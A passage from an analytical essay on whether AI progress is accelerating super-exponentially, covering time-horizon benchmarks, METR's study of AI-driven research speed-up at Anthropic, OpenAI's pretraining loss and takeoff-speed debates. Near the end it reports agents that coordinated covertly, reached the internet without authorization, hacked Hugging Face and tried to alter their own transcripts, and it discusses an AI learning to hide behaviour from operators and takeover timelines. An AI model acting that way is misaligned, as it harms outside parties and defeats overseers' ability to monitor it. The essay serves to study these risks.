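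Epoch AI's index could have a similar flaw, because many of the tests added since 2024 measure reasoning and separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests do. If so, the same artifact might explain the 2024 speed-up in both measures. Lewis admits the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

### A second change of pace?

None of Epoch AI's curves described two separate speed-ups, but newer data suggest there may have been a second. METR found in Anthropic's internal data that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but warned that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

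The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the pace before or after. That explanation fails once unreleased internal models are included.

OpenAI's measure of pretraining, which is how well a model predicts text before any further training, also shows a late change of pace. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, and scores then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onward. OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training. Ord worries that this pattern is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it had little text for the test. If the pattern is real, pretraining began to improve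 quickly again more than a year after reasoning models first sped up progress.

Several steps can produce super-exponential growth, as with Hanson's growth modes, if they continue and don't get smaller. Two possible steps are too few to show such a pattern. The two rates also can't simply be multiplied, because they come from different measures and METR's baseline for Anthropic includes the first year of reasoning models.

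### The problem of scale

Whether AI progress is exponential depends on the unit of measurement. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, discussed below, Naam reports a rule of thumb that a gain of five points on Epoch AI's index goes with a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. If new models raised the index by 15 points every year, the index would grow linearly, while the time horizon of those same models would grow eightfold every year.

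Lewis doubts that equal increases in time horizon represent equal increases in capability. METR estimates that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that one new version added 426, more than all previous AI progress. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task tends to multiply as the task gets harder, so steady improvement in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

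There is still some reason to treat time as a natural unit, since employers pay for labor by the hour. Doubling the time horizon might roughly double the useful work. Lewis gives this argument a little weight but thinks task length is only loosely connected to economic value.

The choice of scale matters more for steady acceleration than for a sudden change of pace. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a gentle curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a sharp corner, so an abrupt change of speed in 2024 would show up on any smoothly related scale. This gives the two-line account only a modest advantage, because the data are too noisy to show whether the corner is sharp. It also doesn't answer Lewis's argument that the corner comes from joining different kinds of test.

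The infinite time horizon that Ord warns about could come from steady progress. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of its steps right, and this share rises by two percentage points a month. The average number of steps per mistake then rises along a hyperbola, from 10 to 12.5, 17, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite in the fifth month, when the model stops making mistakes.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares such cases to the "coordinate singularity" at the edge of a black hole, an infinity that disappears when physicists choose different coordinates. Ord also notes that the time horizon measures duration, not speed, so even an infinite time horizon wouldn't necessarily make the next AI system arrive sooner.

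### What the choice of curve does to forecasts

The best-known forecast in which time horizons grow super-exponentially is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Naam describes its fast-takeoff chart, by late 2026 AI would be able to do software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it would be able to do tasks that take them more than a year.

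A reasonable argument supports steady acceleration. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, because both need much the same skills in planning and correcting mistakes. If AI acquired those skills, the length of the tasks it can complete might grow from one year to two more easily than it grew from one hour to two.

The next table shows how many months three curves would take to go from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to longer tasks. A work-month is 167 hours and a work-year is 2,000.

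| Growth of the 50 percent horizon | One work-month | One work-year | Ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every seven months | 24 | 49 | 72 |
| Doubles every four months | 14 | 28 | 41 |
| First doubling takes four months, each later one 10 percent less | 12 | 21 | 26 |

The last curve reaches infinity after 40 months. It reaches one work-month only about a month and a half before the four-month exponential does, so data up to that point would barely distinguish them. It reaches ten work-years more than a year before the exponential.

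The main weakness of the super-exponential curve is that when it reaches infinity depends entirely on the assumed doubling times. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months, whether the horizon starts at 16 hours or at one second. With the same first doubling time, it would take 80 months if each doubling were 5 percent shorter than the last, and 27 months if each were 15 percent shorter. We can't yet determine from the data which of these percentages is right, or whether the doublings are getting shorter at all.

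A later model from the AI Futures Project treats this as a quantity to estimate. It includes a factor for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and it also accounts for AI's effect on the pace of research. One of its developers started from a doubling time of 5.5 months, longer than in METR's recent trend, and estimated that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only about 1.1.

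The group's forecasts changed sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the forecaster Eli Lifland had expected AI able to take over AI research around 2030 and now expects it in 2027. The forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had put the chance of acceleration as fast as METR reported at only about 4 percent. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change such dates a lot.

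### Benchmarks and real work

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compared these forecasts with data from inside AI companies. On real research work at Google, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time only at tasks that would take people about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was 16 minutes, which already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high.

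Some of this gap was expected. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027* had also warned that benchmark times and real times could differ considerably. Even after correcting for a full factor of ten, a three- to fourfold gap would remain.

A constant gap would delay the forecasts without changing the shape of the curve. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by 20 months. On the super-exponential curve in the table, starting 33 times lower would delay work-year tasks by only eight months. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for such a gap. The more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts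 implied.

OpenAI's own figures, in *Research acceleration*, are more mixed. Agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take people two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these four numbers gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate it doubles every five months, slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original trend of seven months. The same calculation puts the 80 percent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. The 80 percent result is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones measured, but it agrees well with Naam's figure.

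Both sides could therefore be right about different kinds of progress. Agents are quickly getting better at long tasks that they used to fail, but they are still unreliable at short ones. Progress on long tasks is useful when a researcher can check the result and try again, while reliability matters more when nobody is checking.

These figures also depend on which tasks researchers give to AI. People may trust better agents with harder or vaguer work, which would hold down the success rate even if the agents were improving quickly. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent that involved launching them and 25 percent that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers shifted from one kind of request to another, the average horizon could rise or fall without any change in the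 AI.

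## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Benchmark scores show that AI progress has sped up, but they don't show why. Companies might have bought more chips or adopted a new training method, and neither would be a feedback loop. Finding out whether AI itself is responsible requires looking at how the companies do their research.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and figures for training compute and headcount. They published their findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

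On AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), which replots METR's time-horizon graph, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. Equal gains on such an index correspond to multiplying the time horizon by roughly equal factors, so a line twice as steep means the time horizon's exponential growth rate has about doubled.

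The interval covers only the statistical noise in the scores. METR's staff had other doubts too, and they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress.

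METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise, the pace would have reached about 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. The same calculation gives a multiplier of 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end.

METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Bigger training runs usually produce better models, but compute had already been growing for years, and steady growth would only have kept progress at its old pace. To double the pace, compute would have had to grow much faster. If each quadrupling of compute adds the same number of points to the index, a company that used to quadruple its compute every year would have had to increase it 16-fold a year instead.

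Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added supporting detail a month later, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Factors other than AI could still explain this, such as a larger staff, more computing power for experiments, or a training method that people worked out themselves.

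The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that a new training method, large-scale reinforcement learning, may explain Anthropic's recent speed-up. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's pace has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic may just have got the gain from reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because agents weren't good enough then.

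This is a serious objection to treating late 2025 as a second change of pace for the whole industry. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI has become the main cause since. The scores alone can't separate AI's effect from that of other causes. dprkay suggests there may instead have been a one-time jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, which also fits the data quite well.

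Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about how to combine them.

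METR exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

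### Are researchers twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that.

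A twelvefold gain per researcher doesn't have to make the whole company's research twelve times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Suppose that researchers account for a third of the inputs to research and computing power for the rest, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly 1. With the same computers, progress would then speed up by a factor of

12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3

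which is close to METR's estimate. So the two figures are compatible, but this does little to confirm either of them, since a different share for researchers would give a different answer.

The twelvefold figure is weak evidence because it comes from informal Slack polls, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Presumably some of the extra work wasn't worth doing without AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped.

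Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as they had before AI agents became common. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption about the code seems the weakest part of the argument, because people have less reason to keep code short when one AI system writes it and another reads it.

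### OpenAI's pretraining record

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the company's pretraining scores since GPT-3.5. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

loss = −average of log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

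Perplexity is e raised to the loss. With a loss of 0.91, roughly GPT-4's score, perplexity is about 2.5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. At 0.76, the score of the model that began solving major mathematics problems for OpenAI, perplexity is about 2.1. OpenAI tested every model on the same collection of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

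In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This striking change does not mean that AI research has sped up sevenfold. The old rate was low partly because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved for almost three years. The LessWrong user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the turn as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all those ideas together and then trained on the much larger computers it had acquired in the meantime, loss would fall sharply without any help from AI.

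Loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and autumn 2026, an average of a little over 0.04 a year. That is about twice the rate METR calculated for the years before the turn and about a quarter of the rate after it. If gw is right about the backlog, loss should start falling more slowly once OpenAI has used it up.

OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. But AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and Pachocki thinks it could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

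Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is the measurement artifact Ord suspects, but he mentions one possible problem with the data. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new method represents the same code with 5 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model no better than GPT-4 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a real improvement of 0.05 would not show up in the scores. This could make the loss curve before 2026 look flatter than it was, but a change made in 2024 can't explain why loss began to fall sharply two years later.

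A result from Microsoft also suggests that the recent scores aren't a quirk of OpenAI's models. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 on the same code, divided into tokens in the same way, and measured a loss of 0.819, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The scale makes the curve harder to interpret. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37 percent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, and 71 percent if it is 0.7. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, even though each small gain would then bring a larger improvement in ability. So a straight line on this graph is not the same as exponential growth, and a flattening line wouldn't prove that AI progress had slowed.

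Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a measure is that it ignores reinforcement learning. His reply of December 4 compares loss with scores on AECI, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

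From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, scores rose from 130 to 140 at almost the same loss. Anyone who tracked only pretraining would have missed the acceleration that reasoning models brought in 2024.

Pachocki had proposed using loss to set limits on the pace of AI development. Kaplan also objected that, under such limits, companies could game the number or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Kaplan's first objection matters most for the shape of progress. OpenAI's record shows that one part of AI development has sped up sharply, but Anthropic's index is a better guide to the combined result.

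### Testing AI as a researcher

The company-wide figures mix AI's contribution with everything else that changed during the year. Giving AI systems research problems to solve is more direct.

In an internal Anthropic test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Such a large gain is possible partly because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. A company's real training code has already been improved many times, so the same skill would speed it up much less.

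The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to real competition. It is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR classified which improvements came from people and which from AI agents. 4o4-ai's summary of the METR study lists several reasons for caution. An agent may have read about a technique instead of inventing it, the public record leaves out failed attempts, and a technique that helps a small model may not help a much larger one.

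How agents compare with people also depends on the budget. An agent may find cheap improvements quickly and then stall, while a team of people would keep making progress for as long as the money lasted. A single score can't show this difference, so METR's *Notes* from July 2026 survey ways to compare agents with people as spending rises. An expenditure horizon is the budget above which people get more for the money than agents do. If agents do better with up to $1,000 and people do better with more, the horizon is $1,000. A rising horizon would mean that AI was taking over larger research projects and not just doing small ones more cheaply. The horizon is therefore more informative about automation than a record time, though it still has the limits of the contest it is measured on.

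Anthropic also tracks how much of its real research AI does, on a scale from level 0 (no AI involved) to level 5 (AI works entirely on its own). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but no area of research had reached level 5.

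Even if AI did that 26 percent instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To double the overall pace, people would also have to do the remaining 74 percent about one and a half times as fast. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that the gains so far come mainly from AI assisting people and much less from AI working alone. It also suggests that research could speed up further if AI can take over the remaining work.

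The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI judge AI's work carries risks. A task completed from a general instruction is also not necessarily important. The slow growth of OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work shows that AI can take on larger tasks and still fail often at small ones.

### What a doubled pace implies about the curve

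If METR is right, Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both super-exponential growth and a faster exponential would begin with such a speedup. As AI keeps improving, the pace would then keep rising under super-exponential growth but stay near its new level under a faster exponential.

The table shows how many points Anthropic's index would gain from now if it kept gaining 29 points a year, or if that pace doubled again every year.

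| Months from now | Steady new pace | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 17 |
| 12 | 29 | 42 |
| 18 | 44 | 76 |

METR's 95 percent interval for the current pace corresponds to roughly 23 to 43 points a year. The accelerating index would still be just inside the range we'd expect from a steady pace after a year, but clearly above it after 18 months, when a steady pace would give at most about 64 points.

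The pace of research may already be rising further. METR found signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, and lists this as a reason its estimate may be too low. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and Anthropic redacted the details. The employees' reports also suggest an increase. If their productivity really rose from sixfold to twelvefold within a few months, the earlier calculation implies that the pace of research rose from about 1.8 to 2.3 times normal. But that difference is well within METR's margin of error, so the index can't yet confirm it.

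The feedback loop has also had little time to operate. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, too close together for each to have done much of the research behind the next. Because a model has to be in use for some time before it contributes to a successor, the scores since October 2025 probably reflect only a few full cycles of the loop. That is too few to tell whether the one doubling so far will be followed by others.

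A further rise would support the super-exponential model only if better AI caused it. Another new training method, or another backlog like the one gw describes, could steepen the curve for a year without making the next year faster. A flat pace could also mislead, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed limits on AI development. If they slow down on purpose, the index may level off even though the loop could have kept accelerating.

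## Does the shape of the curve matter more than unfriendly AI or competition?

Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI usually concern unfriendly AI or competition. Unfriendly AI, now usually called misaligned AI, has goals that conflict with human interests. Competition is the race between companies and countries to build powerful systems first.

The dangers of unfriendly AI and competition arguably both depend on the shape of the growth curve. The curve determines how much AI will change before people notice and correct a mistake, and how far ahead a company gets from a given head start. If AI improves slowly, its developers can find and fix bad goals while the system is still weak, and a rival six months behind is almost level. If progress keeps accelerating, six months may be enough to go from a useful assistant to a system that nobody can stop. Without knowing which to expect, we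 can't say how serious either danger is.

Nobody seems to have published the exact claim that the shape of the curve matters more than unfriendly AI or competition. In a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute, Hall asks whether growth will be exponential or super-exponential, but doesn't rank that question above the other two.

### Who comes close to the claim

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society. They call this question "analytically prior" to whether the change will help or harm, and complain that public debate usually skips it. They describe three possible futures. In stagnation, bottlenecks multiply faster than the innovations that overcome them. In a steady state, innovations keep pace with bottlenecks. In a singularity, each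 innovation makes the next one easier, so innovations outpace bottlenecks.

This supports only part of the claim. A faster exponential could transform society as thoroughly as super-exponential growth, so the question that comes first is more about the size of the change than the shape of the curve. And a question isn't more important just because it comes first logically. If AI won't transform society, the worst dangers disappear, but if it will, we still don't know whether the result will be good.

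*2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reprints Hanson's response to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had warned that AI might destroy what people value unless its designers gave it the right goals. Hanson thought this worry had little to do with AI. He argued that human power has grown at an increasing rate, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. People's lives therefore overlap more and more with those of younger, more powerful generations who want different things. Hanson saw fear of AI as a new version of this old conflict, caused by faster change.

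In Hanson's account of growth modes, an 80-year life covered less than a tenth of a doubling of the farming economy and covers about five doublings of the industrial economy. If the next mode doubled output every month, the same lifespan would cover 960 doublings. That would be a faster exponential, so Hanson's argument depends on how fast growth is, not on the shape of the curve.

The replies printed with the comment raise a bigger problem. Earlier generations disagreed about gods and enemies, but seldom had both the power and the wish to exterminate their ancestors. An AI system's goal might be to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware. If values can differ that much, the goals of AI matter a great deal however fast the world is changing.

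Other writers treat the growth question as fundamental without calling the other questions subsidiary. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, quotes Sandberg on the lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Sandberg thought this might be "the most important and hardest problem to crack", because superintelligence could change humanity's situation more than anything else, for good or ill. A growth model can't show whether that change would be good or bad.

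In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that implausible growth assumptions underlie the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If he is right, warnings that assume such a sudden leap rest on an implausible premise, whatever goals the AI would have had. His argument doesn't affect warnings about slower progress.

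### How views on speed shaped views on danger

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people build on one another's inventions over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to take between a few hours and a few years to go from roughly human-like to vastly superhuman.

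Paul Christiano later argued that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest effects to transforming the world, would probably be gradual, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* proposed a test for slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

These expectations led to different ideas about what to do, because the shape of the curve helps determine which danger is more urgent. In a slow takeoff, people would see the danger coming, could experiment on slightly weaker AI systems and could involve governments, but many companies and countries would be competing and nobody would control the outcome. In a fast takeoff, researchers would need a finished theory of how to give AI safe goals before they could test it, and whoever built the first such system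 would control what happened next. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the slower a takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering governments and companies and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

However, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how abrupt the change would be, and "slow" and "fast" don't correspond to the two models of growth. Christiano describes AI as another step in growth that is already hyperbolic, so the side that expected gradual change also expected super-exponential growth. A smooth hyperbola easily passes his test. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, successive doublings of the world economy might take 25, 17, 12, 8, 5.4 and 3.7 years, with several more before one took less than a year. A sudden switch from doubling every 25 years to doubling every month would fail the test, although it is a faster exponential.

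Yudkowsky also denied that economic growth would give any warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their exchange, he expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year, with regulation keeping useful AI out of much of the economy, until AI suddenly kills everyone. He argues that an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything, because people might still catch it. A smooth improvement in its ability to hide could therefore produce a sudden change in its behavior.

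Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't change so smoothly. In a nuclear chain reaction, a multiplication factor of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold. Recent experience supports Christiano here, since AI assisted researchers for some time before it could complete much of their work with little supervision.

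Christiano is still worried, despite being right about this. In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes similar alarm from others, but calls the fear of a government's overthrow within six months an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

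METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace caused much of this alarm. But at double the pace, a danger that was ten years away would still be five years away. Bringing it within six months would take a twentyfold speed-up. People who have moved their forecasts that far must expect the pace to keep rising, or now think that AI needs to improve much less before it becomes dangerous. For the first group, much of the fear comes from the shape of the curve.

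### What a head start is worth

The case for putting the curve first is strongest for competition. Suppose that a rival follows the same path as the leader but reaches every level d years later. If the growth rate is a constant k, the leader's technology is better than the rival's by a factor of

advantage = e^(k × d)

With a growth rate of 2.2 per year and a rival half a year behind, the leader's technology level is e^1.1, or about 3, times the rival's. This ratio stays the same however long the race lasts.

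In model S, the earlier super-exponential example, the growth rate starts at 1.1 and keeps rising, so the advantage depends on the date t:

advantage = [(1 − 0.22(t − d)) / (1 − 0.22t)]^5

| Year | Constant rate of 2.2, rival 6 months behind | Model S, 3 months behind | Model S, 6 months behind | Model S, 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
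| 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 12 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 26 | 180 |

These delays are realistic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. On a super-exponential curve, a lead that hardly matters today could become decisive without getting any longer. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might gain a decisive military advantage this way, for example in cyberspace, and that the prospect could tempt its rivals to attack first.

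The same table shows how much AI changes while people respond to a problem. If a government takes six months to notice a danger and act, AI improves threefold in that time at the constant rate. In model S, it improves 1.7-fold in the six months before the start and 26-fold in the six months before year 4. At a constant growth rate, a government that responds quickly enough today will still be quick enough later, at least if the danger depends on proportional improvement. Under super-exponential growth, any fixed response time eventually becomes too slow, which seems the best reason to care about the shape itself.

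The table leaves out a few things that could shrink the leader's advantage. Rivals can copy published methods or steal unpublished ones, which shortens the delay. A 26-fold advantage in software also does not give a 26-fold advantage in war or business. And if the technology has a ceiling, the rival catches up. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level, a leader in model S would be about 14 times as advanced as a rival six months behind when the leader reached it, and the rival would reach it six months later. Those six months might still be long enough for the leader to stop the rival by force.

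### A faster exponential can be just as dangerous

In the formula for a constant growth rate, doubling the rate has the same effect as doubling the delay. A fast enough exponential can therefore have all the effects that make super-exponential growth frightening. Ord's example of research that runs ten times as fast would raise the growth rate from 1.1 to 11. A half-year lead would then give a 245-fold advantage, more than nine times the advantage in model S at year 4. In the two years it took to pass a law, there would be as much progress as the old pace would produce in twenty. And growth could be alarmingly fast even without a singularity if Hanson is right that the next growth mode could double the world economy within weeks.

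Even today's pace strains institutions. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei calls policymaking "slow and rickety" and worries that early government action is at least a year behind the technology. If AI becomes three times as advanced every year, a rule that is a year late is designed for AI a third as advanced as the AI it applies to.

Speed matters most where AI can accelerate a danger but not the protection against it. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. In cybersecurity, attack and defense are both mostly digital and might speed up together. AI could also speed up AI safety research. If that research kept pace with everything else, a steeper curve would leave less time between improvements in AI, but not necessarily less safety research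 for each one.

But people can't think or deliberate much faster than they do now, so human oversight would still suffer. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to spot problems in it.

### Bad goals can do harm at any speed

AI systems have already acted against their developers' wishes without an intelligence explosion. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months, more powerful misaligned agents could build lasting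 networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A slower curve gives people more time to learn from such incidents, but only if they can see what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss an AI that partly understands its situation and avoids some of the things its operators would object to. Yudkowsky expects the operators to conclude that the AI is good, when in fact it has begun learning not to get caught. If he is right, people could become more confident after several quiet years even though they were no safer.

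The dispute over how much time safety requires shows that the shape of the curve isn't all that matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow AI's improvement so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and societies, such as how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can examine the model's inner workings, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

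Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The group doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to give superintelligent AI safe goals. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts Amodei's claim that good practice and moderate caution are enough, and says Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it.

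Amodei and his critics all expect fast progress and worry about AI helping to build its successors. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe, so they could agree on the exact growth curve for the next five years and still disagree about whether to stop.

### Competition and policy also change the curve

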